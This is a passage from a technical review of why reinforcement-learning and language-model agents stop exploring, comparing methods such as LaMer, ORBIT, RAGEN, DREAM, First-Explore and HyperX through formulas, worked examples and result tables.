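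So premature commitment was still common in some leading models at the start of 2026, but Claude Opus 4.5's coverage shows that it isn't inherent to language models. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the results don't show how well the newer ones explore.

### Giving early attempts credit for later success

If scoring episodes separately removes an agent's reason to explore, scoring them together should restore it. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* tests this with a method called LaMer. Ordinary reinforcement learning samples a group of independent attempts at each task, whereas LaMer runs up to three attempts in sequence. After each failure, the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and both the attempt and the reflection stay in its context for the next try.

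Let gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ be the usual discounted return from step t to the end of episode n. LaMer credits the action at step t with this return and with the full returns of the episodes that follow:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ + γ_traj g₀⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ + γ_traj² g₀⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾ + …

A second discount factor, γ_traj, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later episodes count. At 0, the formula reduces to ordinary single-episode training. At 1, every episode counts equally, as in the cumulative objective of RL².

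Suppose an agent has three attempts at a task, and success is worth 1 and ends the trial. It could guess each time, with a 40% chance of success per attempt, or spend the first attempt gathering information, with no chance of success, and then have a 90% chance on each later attempt. Exploring gives it a 99% chance of success within three attempts, compared with 78% for guessing. But with a discount factor γ_traj of 0.6, guessing has a discounted value of 0.60 and exploring 0.57, so training would favour guessing. At 0.9, the values are 0.73 and 0.88, so training would favour exploring. The preference switches at a γ_traj of about 0.64.

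A higher factor was not always better. Success within three attempts was highest with γ_traj at 0.6 on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and on the WebShop shopping task. A value of 0.9 helped on Minesweeper, where the agent must uncover hidden cells.

The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest ordinary method in the paper. Both trained Qwen3-4B on the same number of trajectories, but LaMer took about twice as long because its attempts can't run in parallel.

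| Task | Method | Success within 1 attempt | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

Extra attempts barely helped the ordinary agent. In Minesweeper, its success rate was 52% after one attempt and 55% after three, so when it failed on a board it nearly always failed again. If every board were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the rate after three attempts would have been 89%. LaMer did worse on the first attempt in two of the three tasks but much better by the third attempt, as one would expect from an agent that gives up some early success for information.

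Sokoban doesn't fit this explanation as well, because the agent can see the whole board and has no hidden facts to discover. The written reflections seem to matter most there. When LaMer kept the record of past attempts but not the reflections, its third-attempt success on Sokoban fell to 34.8%, below GiGPO's. On Minesweeper and WebShop, the same version still reached 69.5% and 89.3%, well above GiGPO, so the gain on those tasks doesn't depend on reflection.

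A LaMer trial also ends at the first success, so the agent never has to choose between returning to a reward it has found and looking for a better one. The experiment therefore can't detect an agent settling for a known reward, but it does test whether an agent stops repeating an approach that has failed.

### Diversity as the entropy of distinct trajectories

To measure exploration more directly, the LaMer researchers sampled several trajectories for each task and grouped those with identical states and actions. They measured diversity as the entropy of the distribution of trajectories across these groups. This uses the same formula as visitation entropy, but measures how much whole attempts differ rather than how evenly one agent spreads its time over states.

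The untrained model had the highest diversity. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it substantially, and LaMer preserved more of it. But the untrained model also succeeded least, at 6.8% on the first attempt at Sokoban and 1.4% on WebShop, so much of its diversity was evidently error.

The measure can also give good exploration a low score. An agent that always searches the left room first, then the middle, then the right would make the same first attempt every time and score 0, although it searches the whole house. Conversely, two Minesweeper attempts that open the same safe cells in a different order count as distinct, even if they reveal the same information. The drop under ordinary training therefore shows that the agent became more predictable, but telling whether it explored less would require checking what its later attempts added to its earlier ones.

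### Training on some games and testing on others

LaMer's main tests used new examples of the games it had trained on. It also did better than ordinary training on two kinds of household task it hadn't practised, scoring 81.0% against 58.1% on one and 50.2% against 36.0% on the other. However, both kinds of task were in a familiar environment.

Lin and colleagues ran a harder test with a method called ORBIT. They trained Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, then tested them on two new games, Maze and Mastermind. The agent sees only the squares around it in Maze, and deduces a hidden sequence from feedback on its guesses in Mastermind. Each task allowed three episodes, and the reward was the undiscounted number of successful episodes. ORBIT had no reflection step, so the comparison isolates the effect of training across episodes better than LaMer's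 does.

The table gives the success rate in the third episode for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary single-episode training | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

On Mastermind, ordinary training on the same five games made the model slightly worse, while ORBIT more than doubled its success rate. ORBIT's advantage on Maze is smaller. Each game had 256 test tasks, so a 10-point gap is a little over twice its sampling error. That estimate doesn't account for differences between training runs.

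A 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2's average score across the two games. Larger models gained most in the third episode and little in the first, where the largest sometimes did worse than a smaller one. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models use the first episode more for gathering information. The size comparison used each model's checkpoint with the best third-episode score, so it probably overstates the performance of all of them.

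They also counted the new states that an agent visited after it had failed:

| | New states in episode 2, after one failure | New states in episode 3, after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1.64 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary single-episode training | 4.11 | 1.27 |
| ORBIT | 4.69 | 1.48 |

ORBIT explored the most, but ordinary training accounts for about four-fifths of the increase in the second episode. The counts also aren't strictly comparable, because each agent's figure covers only the tasks it failed, and a better agent fails on fewer and probably harder tasks. So the counts are weak evidence that training across episodes made the agent search more widely. The third-episode success rates are stronger evidence that the agent made better use of earlier attempts.

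Neither LaMer nor ORBIT included a task like Norman and Clune's bandit, in which exploring means giving up a safe reward. Language models may have an advantage on such tasks because they can use information in their context before reinforcement learning begins. Their p would then start above zero, and perhaps above the break-even point. But Chen and colleagues found that training on bandits made language models more likely to abandon the best arm early, so a higher starting p doesn't guarantee that they will avoid the failure.

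### When rewards for the same task stop varying

The studies so far examined trained agents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, looked for signs during training that an agent was about to deteriorate. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on a bandit, Sokoban, Frozen Lake and WebShop. In each round, the agent made 16 attempts from each of eight starting situations, or prompts. For each prompt x, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the rewards:

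U(x) = standard deviation of R(τ) over attempts at x

This is the within-task spread, and it differs from the spread across tasks or seeds that a learning curve's band usually shows.

Performance under the basic method improved at first and then collapsed on every task except WebShop. In the bandit task, the agent's reasoning was varied early in training but later repeated the same few phrases. Wang and colleagues call this an "Echo Trap", in which training reinforces a phrase that happened to come before a reward, so the agent repeats the phrase and it appears more often in the next training data.

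The spread of rewards often changed before performance did. On Frozen Lake with PPO, a common algorithm, the spread dropped sharply at step 40 and average reward collapsed at step 90. On the bandit, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, while reward kept rising until step 120. On Sokoban, the spread and average reward fell together near step 10, so there was no advance warning. Spikes in the size of the weight updates came later, and agents rarely recovered after them.

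A fall in the spread is ambiguous on its own. If every attempt earns either 0 or 1 and a fraction q succeed, the standard deviation of the rewards is √[q(1 − q)], which is largest when half the attempts succeed and 0 when all succeed or all fail. On Frozen Lake, the spread dropped when performance was close to its best, so an engineer who saw only the drop couldn't have known whether the agent had mastered the task or was about to collapse.

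To test whether low spread in rewards contributes to collapse, Wang and colleagues removed the prompts with the least varied rewards from each round. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping 75% of the data delayed collapse from about step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it during the experiment. The benefit was smaller with GRPO. These results suggest that low spread contributes to collapse and is not only a symptom of it.

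### Varied reasoning that ignores the input

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found that an agent's reasoning can stay varied while it stops responding to the task. They call this template collapse. Entropy, the usual measure of variety, doesn't reveal it, because it combines two things:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

Here X is the input, including everything the agent has seen and done so far, and Z is the reasoning the agent writes next. H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning, and H(Z|X) is the variety that remains when the input is fixed. The mutual information, I(X;Z), measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input.

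Suppose there are four equally likely mazes. One agent has two descriptions for each maze, eight in all, and picks between the two at random. Its descriptions have a total entropy of 3 bits, of which 2 are mutual information with the maze and 1 is variety within a maze, H(Z|X). A second agent has eight stock phrases and picks one at random in every maze. Its total entropy is also 3 bits, but the mutual information is 0 and H(Z|X) is 3 bits. A researcher who measured only H(Z|X) would think the second agent's reasoning was richer.

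Mutual information is impractical to calculate exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues use a retrieval test. They take a batch of P prompts and several pieces of reasoning that the agent wrote for each. For every piece, they calculate how likely the model would be to write it in response to each prompt. The test counts a success if the original prompt gives the highest probability. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the prompt, the success rate falls to chance, 1/P, which is 1.56% for 64 prompts. The calculation needs no second model and reuses attempts from training.

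During training without any countermeasure, retrieval accuracy fell well before task success did, while the conditional entropy H(Z|X) stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, one version of the mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success. The correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14, so higher entropy went with slightly lower success.

The correlation of 0.39 is only moderate, with at least one clear exception. When Wang and colleagues kept all the prompts but trained on only the eight best and eight worst attempts at each, success on Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual-information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20. An agent could also score high on the retrieval test by merely restating the maze before acting on habit, because the restatement identifies the prompt.

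### Low reward variance as a cause

Wang and colleagues explain template collapse by how training uses rewards. As in the methods that CovGPO builds on, training compares each attempt's reward with the average for its prompt, so the task contributes nothing to the update when all the attempts earn the same. More generally, the task's contribution can't exceed a constant times the square root of the variance:

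|g_task(x)| ≤ C √Var(R | X = x)

Training usually also includes two terms that don't depend on reward. One keeps the model close to its original version, and the other encourages varied output. Their strength doesn't fall when rewards stop varying, so they dominate the update on prompts where all attempts earn about the same reward. Training then pushes the agent to write fluent, varied text, with little pressure to make it fit the task.

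Low variance in reward is both a symptom and a cause of an agent's failure to explore. An agent that repeats itself earns similar rewards on every attempt, which weakens the signal that could have changed its behaviour.

For a direct test, Wang and colleagues sorted Sokoban prompts by reward variance and trained four models, each on one quarter of them:

| Prompts used for training | Success | Mutual-information measure | Entropy |
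|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Training on the two low-variance quarters worked about half as well. The last row also has the lowest mutual information but the second-highest entropy, as the theory predicts. Success is essentially equal in the last two rows, although the paper describes it as falling steadily from top to bottom.

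The groups also differed in which puzzles they contained. Prompts on which every attempt earns the same reward are mostly those the agent always solves or always fails, so the agent may learn less from them for that reason too. The experiment with the best and worst attempts partly controls for this, since it increased the variance without dropping any prompts. Increasing the variance this way helped, but less than selecting high-variance prompts, which raised success to 23.6%.

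Reward variance is useful only when it reflects what the agent did. In a version of Frozen Lake where the ice moved the agent at random, selecting high-variance prompts helped at low and moderate levels of randomness, but the benefit disappeared at 80% and above. At those levels, luck produced most of the variation, so the agent could learn little from high-variance prompts.

### Repetitive reasoning and failure to explore

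Template collapse and fixation can occur together, but neither implies the other. The bandit in *RAGEN* allows only one choice per episode, so the agent can't explore and then use what it learned, yet its reasoning still became repetitive. In Sokoban the whole board is visible, so the agent can fail through formulaic planning even when there is nothing left to discover.

The largest Gemma model shows the reverse. In the UCB test, it wrote usually correct calculations based on its own history, then returned to a familiar arm. A retrieval test would probably have matched those calculations to the right histories easily, so the agent could have passed while leaving many arms untried. An agent could also explore well with a fixed template. If it writes "try the nearest door I haven't opened" at every step in every house, it searches systematically even though its reasoning reveals almost nothing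 about the house.

Mutual information between input and reasoning can detect an agent that has started ignoring its task, but detecting fixation requires looking at the agent's actions. In *Look Before You Leap*, for example, 63.4% of the actions in the task-trained agent's failed attempts were repeats, and it never recovered from an error. The retrieval idea could also be applied to actions. One could give an agent different first-episode histories of the same maze, some with a good reward and some with an empty corridor, and test whether one can tell from its second-episode route which history it received. If not, the agent isn't adapting to what it found, even if its routes vary.

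## Training changes that restore exploration

In the simplified formula for the gain from exploring, e × (npg − c), an agent explores with probability e, loses c in immediate reward, then takes a share p of n later chances worth g each. Researchers can remove the immediate loss, raise p by some other means, or keep e from falling until p has risen. If one of these changes alone restores exploration, that supports the view that the problem it addresses caused the fixation. Most published methods change several things at once, so their control experiments are often better evidence of the cause than their headline scores.

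### Ignoring the reward from early episodes

The oldest of these remedies removes the penalty for exploring. In *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained RL² on Krazy World, a family of gridworlds in which the effects of coloured tiles change from task to task. They saw in the trajectories that the agent repeatedly found one goal square and then stopped exploring, although a world could hold several.

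Their variant, E-RL², sets aside some episodes of each trial for exploration. The agent still sees the rewards it collects there, but training replaces them with zero when it calculates the return from step i onward:

R(i) = Σ γʲ rⱼ χⱼ, summed over steps j from i to the end of the trial

χⱼ is 0 in an exploratory episode and 1 in any other, so an exploratory action gets credit only for reward the agent earns in later, non-exploratory episodes. With three exploratory episodes, E-RL² had the best final score of the four methods on Krazy World. It also solved many of the mazes in a second test, while RL² solved them only sporadically. However, the researchers scored only the fourth and fifth episodes, which suits E-RL²'s objective better than RL²'s. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much exploration improved.

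E-RL² sets c to zero but does not raise p, so it could still fail in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Norman and Clune add that training must identify which of several exploratory episodes helped, and that the designer must choose the number of these episodes in advance and use it for both easy and hard tasks.

Recent methods for language-model agents use related objectives. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* offers E-RL²'s zeroing of rewards as an option. *MAGE* (2026) rewards each episode for its improvement on the one before, R(τₙ) − R(τₙ₋₁). If later rewards are not discounted, these differences add up to the return of the last episode minus the starting value. Returns of 0, 0 and 1 give the same total as returns of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so a poor early episode does not lower the total.

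With this reward, agents reached 91.4% success on ALFWorld and 100% on WebShop. When the researchers instead rewarded each episode's full return, as LaMer does, agents reached 89.8% on ALFWorld but improved by only about 0.8% on WebShop. LaMer's own agents did well on WebShop, so the poor result may come from this implementation rather than from cumulative reward itself.

### Learning what to look for

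DREAM, the method of Liu and colleagues, lets an agent learn to exploit before it can explore. It relies on a label for each training task, such as a serial number for each kitchen. An encoder turns the label μ into a code z, and an exploitation policy learns to solve the task from that code. Training maximises

(expected return when the policy receives z) − λ I(z; μ)

The second term is the mutual information between the code and the label, and λ sets how heavily training penalises it. The encoder therefore keeps facts that help the agent earn reward, such as where the ingredients are, and drops the rest, such as the colour of the walls.

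A separate exploration policy learns to recover the code. A decoder q estimates z from what the explorer has seen so far, and each step earns

log q(z | record after the step) − log q(z | record before it) − a small step cost

Suppose a sign has three equally likely colours and the code records only the colour. Reading the sign raises the probability of the right code from 1/3 to nearly 1, which earns the explorer a reward of about log 3, or 1.1, even if the exploitation policy can't yet use the information. In a new task, where the label is useless, the decoder produces the code from the exploration episode.

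Liu and colleagues report that DREAM achieved returns 90% higher than the methods they compared it with. In the cooking task, its returns were 3.8 times those of E-RL².

The IMPORT method is a useful control because it also receives the task labels during training but learns exploration and exploitation together. On the bus tasks it did no better than an agent that doesn't explore, and in the cooking task it succeeded only when it had the label. Access to labels was therefore not enough, which supports the claim that each skill was interfering with learning the other. Liu and colleagues also removed DREAM's penalty on information. The agent then spent its exploration episode riding buses that were never useful, and its return fell. In tasks without such distractions, removing the penalty made little difference.

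DREAM's dependence on labels is also its main weakness. A label is an arbitrary number, so the encoder can't transfer what it learned about one training task to the next. Norman and Clune argue that this makes DREAM hard to apply when every training task is unique, and that it prevents the agent from building skill through progressively harder tasks. The encoder also needs tasks that the agent can solve once it has the code. If finding any reward is difficult even with the code, the explorer has nothing useful to recover.

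Other methods reward information whether or not the task requires it. *MetaCURE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) rewards its explorer with the difference between the prediction errors of two models, one given only the agent's history and the other also given the task. Both models predict pure noise equally badly, so noise earns almost no reward. In a noisy region of the test environment, the error of the model given the task averaged 1.312, but the explorer's reward averaged −0.006, so the explorer learned to ignore the noise. It could still earn reward for useless facts that differ between tasks, such as the exact penalty for a bad action.

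*Look Before You Leap* trains language-model agents by alternating exploration steps with task steps. The agent is rewarded in exploration steps for the share of listed checkpoints it discovers, and in task steps for succeeding at the task. It is therefore under no pressure to finish quickly during exploration steps.

### Separate policies for exploring and exploiting

Norman and Clune's First-Explore needs no task labels, and its final score counts every episode. It trains two policies that share one transformer and differ only in the last layer. Each round of training within a task has three steps:

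1. The explorer plays an episode, which joins the record that both policies can read.
2. The exploiter reads the record and plays one episode for reward. That episode does not join the record.
3. If the exploiter's return at least equals its best so far in this task, a copy of the network learns to imitate the exploiter's actions. If the return is strictly higher than the best so far, the copy also learns to imitate the explorer's actions from step 1.

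The copy periodically replaces the original. The "best so far" starts at 0 in all three of the test domains.

In the treasure rooms, suppose the explorer steps on a trap worth −3 and then on a treasure worth 1. Its own return is −2, but if the exploiter then collects only the treasure, the exploiter's return of 1 exceeds the starting value of 0, so training reinforces the explorer's episode. If the explorer has found no treasure, the exploiter can stand still and match the starting value. The exploiter can therefore learn to be cautious without making the explorer cautious too.

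After training, the researchers try each possible switch point k on new tasks, with the explorer playing the first k episodes and the exploiter playing the rest. They keep the k with the highest average total reward. Choosing k this way requires no retraining.

First-Explore averaged 127.7 on the deceptive bandit, 2.0 in the treasure rooms and 0.47 in Ray Maze, compared with 56.1, 0.2 and 0.07 for the best older meta-RL method. These results fit the diagnosis, because First-Explore's training signal does not penalize the explorer for giving up immediate reward. But its network and learning rule also differ from those of the older methods, so a cleaner test would keep First-Explore's network and learning rule and add that penalty. If the agent then stopped exploring, the penalty would be the likely reason.

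First-Explore doesn't fully remove the chicken-and-egg problem, because the explorer still depends on the exploiter for its training signal. Norman and Clune say the exploiter can first learn from random exploration, which gives the explorer something to improve on. This should work if random behaviour sometimes finds a useful reward, but may fail if it almost never does. Training was also slow. Each run took 20 hours on the bandit, 50 in the treasure rooms and 75 in Ray Maze, using one GPU.

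#### Short-sighted exploration and a fixed switch

The explorer gets credit only for the exploiter's next episode, so it can explore well in each episode but poorly overall. Norman and Clune give the example of someone who has four days to explore a plain and starts from its centre every morning. Walking outward in a spiral covers as much new ground as possible on the first day, but means crossing old ground on the later days. Covering one quarter of the plain each day is just as good on the first day and much better over all four. Norman and Clune suggest crediting the explorer with a weighted sum of later exploitation returns.

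The fixed switch point also loses reward, and the loss is easy to calculate for Ray Maze, where a trial has four episodes. Suppose the explorer tries a new goal location each time, at an average cost of 0.4, and the exploiter returns to a treasure whenever the explorer has found one:

| Exploratory episodes | Average cost | Chance of finding a treasure | Episodes left | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
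| 0 | 0 | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 3 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 51% | 2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 66% | 1 | −0.54 |

First-Explore earns 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.50 for a fixed choice. The best possible policy earns 0.64 by exploring again only after a trap.

A more recent method trains the agent to decide when to stop. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (Russo, Welch and Pacchiano, 2025) trains one network to choose queries and another to estimate the probability of each possible answer, such as which arm of a bandit is best. In one version, each query subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, and the agent may stop at any time to receive λ times the probability of the most likely answer. With λ at 20, a final query is worth making only if it is expected to raise that probability by more than 0.05. Training adjusts λ to reach a chosen error rate.

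The agents performed about as well as algorithms designed for particular problems. But training requires the correct answer for every task, and reward collected during the search doesn't count. The stopping rule is also based on reaching a level of confidence, whereas an agent maximizing cumulative reward should consider how many episodes remain in which to use the answer.

#### Unsafe exploration

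First-Explore's explorer learns to ignore negative rewards, including those for harms its designer cares about. Norman and Clune warn that a robot chef might explore by making mistakes that endanger people or damage the kitchen, even when those mistakes carry a negative reward. They propose a safety penalty for the explorer, which should work if the dangerous actions are different from the informative ones. If the agent can learn what an object does only by risking harm, the penalty brings back the deterrent to exploration that First-Explore was designed to remove, and the explorer may learn to avoid the object.

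### Paying the agent for novelty

*Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2021) introduces HyperX, a method built on VariBAD that adds two exploration bonuses to the original reward and reduces them during training. The first bonus rewards unfamiliar combinations of state and VariBAD's belief about the task. HyperX measures familiarity by training a network to predict the output of a fixed random network, because the prediction error is largest for inputs that have rarely appeared in training. The second bonus rewards situations where VariBAD predicts the next reward or state badly, since those provide the data it needs to improve its beliefs.

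The clearest evidence comes from a simulated running robot that has to discover whether forward or backward movement pays. It gets no reward for running until it has moved more than 5 units from the start. HyperX averaged 819.6 and six other methods scored between −1.1 and −0.1. Zintgraf and colleagues then gave an ordinary agent the exact belief about the task at every step:

| Agent with the exact belief | Average return |
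|---|---|
| No bonus | −3.0 |
| Bonus for unfamiliar states | 639 |
| Bonus for unfamiliar combinations of state and belief | 824 |

An exploration bonus helped but perfect inference alone did not, so the failure came from too little exploration during training.

Another experiment reproduces fixation almost exactly. An agent has 50 steps in a three-room gridworld where the first goal gives a reward of 1 per step. Reaching it unlocks a second goal that gives 10, which unlocks a third that gives 100. Every step away from an available goal carries a penalty of 0.1. VariBAD learned to reach the first goal and stay there. With a bonus for unfamiliar states, it reached the second goal but didn't return to the middle room for the third, because it had already been in that room. HyperX found all three goals because the middle room counts as new once the agent's belief has changed. Each method had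 only three runs.

HyperX can also learn to explore despite a mild penalty. In another task, an agent can search tall grass for a treasure or climb a mountain to see where the treasure is. Each step of climbing carries a slightly larger penalty than a step of walking. All ten HyperX runs learned to climb, while VariBAD always searched the grass. Yet HyperX failed in Norman and Clune's treasure rooms. One likely reason is that the agent gets the treasure's coordinates directly on the mountain and can easily learn to use them. In the treasure rooms, it must remember which squares were good and return only to those. If p is still below break-even when the bonus fades, the original penalty makes the agent stop exploring.

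#### A small penalty and a small distraction

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested penalties more directly in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. Their agents had to find an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sent the agent back to the start, but the path stayed the same, so the agent could learn from its mistakes within the 128-step episode. The reward for success was 1. One version subtracted 1/128 for each step off the path. Another had no penalty but added 0.1/128 for each return to a familiar tile. Neither change altered the best policy.

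The table gives success rates over ten seeds, first without a bonus and then with E3B, a bonus for observations unlike those earlier in the episode:

| Memory network | Success reward only | Penalty for leaving the path | Reward for familiar tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% → 18% | 0% → 17% | 3% → 18% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% → 34% | 0% → 31% | 2% → 34% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% → 63% | 0% → 58% | 2% → 62% |
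| No memory | 6% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 1% → 0% |

No network succeeded with the tiny penalty. Without discounting, a 14% chance of success offsets the penalty for 18 steps off the path, so an agent that takes more wrong steps than that earns more by staying put. The bonus restored performance in every network with memory, and a second bonus, NovelD, worked about as well. This is strong evidence that the penalty stopped the agents from exploring, because the same networks recovered when exploration was rewarded again.

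A bonus can also hurt performance. With a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, an agent using a network called RetNet succeeded 75% of the time, but adding the E3B bonus lowered this to 61%. The agent could already learn what to remember from the reward, and the bonus distracted it from this.

### Simpler changes

#### More memory

The same experiment shows why a better memory may not be enough. Without a bonus, GatedDeltaNet did barely better than GRU (17% versus 14%). With a bonus, it did more than three times as well. An agent that rarely explores has little worth remembering, so a researcher who changed only the network might wrongly conclude that memory wasn't a problem. Extending memory is necessary when an agent has too little to carry information between episodes, as in the shortened contexts that Rentschler and Roberts tested, but it doesn't remove a penalty for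 exploring.

#### A longer horizon

Lange and Sprekeler found that agents explore more when they train on longer lifetimes. A longer horizon makes exploring more valuable to an agent that can exploit, but it may do little for one that can't. On the deceptive bandit, extending the earlier break-even calculation from 100 pulls to T gives the share p of later pulls on which the agent must hit the best arm:

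p > 0.337 × T / (T − 9)

The required share is 37% for 100 pulls and still 34% for 1,000, because a longer trial also increases the reward the safe arm would have given. In the treasure rooms, the required share falls from a third of the chances in ten episodes to 3% in 100, but an agent that also returns to traps loses more in longer trials.

#### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for keeping its choices random, so e can't fall to zero while the bonus is strong. Lange and Sprekeler used a bonus that they reduced over training, and considered it crucial to their results. But an entropy bonus rewards randomness whether or not there is anything to learn, and it doesn't directly reward the agent for using what it finds.

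*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* compares an entropy bonus with an objective called ReMax, which scores a policy by the best of M tries. Suppose one arm always pays 2, and the other pays either 0 or a larger amount, with an average of 1. The second arm pays the same amount on every try, but the agent doesn't know in advance which amount it will be. With an entropy bonus, the best policy chooses the uncertain arm equally often whether its larger amount is 2 or 10, because only the average matters. Under ReMax with two tries, the best policy never chooses that arm if it can pay at most 2, but chooses it about 31% of the time if it has a one-in-ten chance of paying 10.

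An algorithm based on ReMax outperformed PPO with an entropy bonus on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. On Craftax, a larger survival game, it performed about as well as a carefully tuned version of PPO. These agents were not meta-learners. The algorithm also relies on estimates of the reward each action will lead to under the current policy. If an agent can't yet exploit what it discovers, those estimates could still be lower for exploring than for playing safe.

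#### Task curricula

A curriculum could let p rise before exploring requires the agent to give up reward. Norman and Clune expect exploration and exploitation to improve in turn as the tasks get harder, and their bandit could be used to test this. RL² learned to explore and exploit well when the first arm gave a reward of 0, so a researcher could start there and gradually raise that reward to 0.5. If the agent kept exploring, this would support the view that fixation depends on the order in which it learns its skills. Norman and Clune trained on the 0 and 0.5 versions separately, so their results don't show whether such a curriculum would work.

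### Matching the remedy to the symptom

An agent that stops exploring may need a different objective, better memory or no change. The measurements in the table help distinguish these cases before new training runs start.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Measurement that would confirm it | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats a safe choice and visits few new states | Training punished exploration before the agent could exploit | It rarely returns to a better reward after being led to it, and a new agent explores when exploring is free | First-Explore, or a curriculum that raises the cost gradually |
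| The agent repeats a safe choice but can use a better reward | It explores too little, although it can exploit | It reliably returns to a better reward after being led to it | A temporary novelty or entropy bonus |
| The agent ignores free sources of information | Exploration and exploitation each depend on the other | It solves the task when given the missing information | DREAM if task labels exist, otherwise First-Explore |
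| The agent almost never finds a reward during training | Rewards are too rare | Few training trials contain any reward, and giving the agent the exact belief doesn't help | HyperX's bonuses |
| The agent keeps visiting new states but its reward stays flat | It doesn't use what it finds | Blocking its memory leaves the score unchanged | Better memory or clearer inputs |
| Later attempts are no better than the first | Training scores each episode separately | The training code gives early actions no credit for later episodes | Credit across episodes, or E-RL² if early rewards don't matter |
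| The agent explores well on training tasks but poorly on new ones | The training tasks are too narrow | Regret is low on training tasks and high on new ones | Training on the tasks it will face |
| The agent never explores, and no known agent earns more | Exploring may not be worthwhile | The best achievable return equals that of the safe choice | None |
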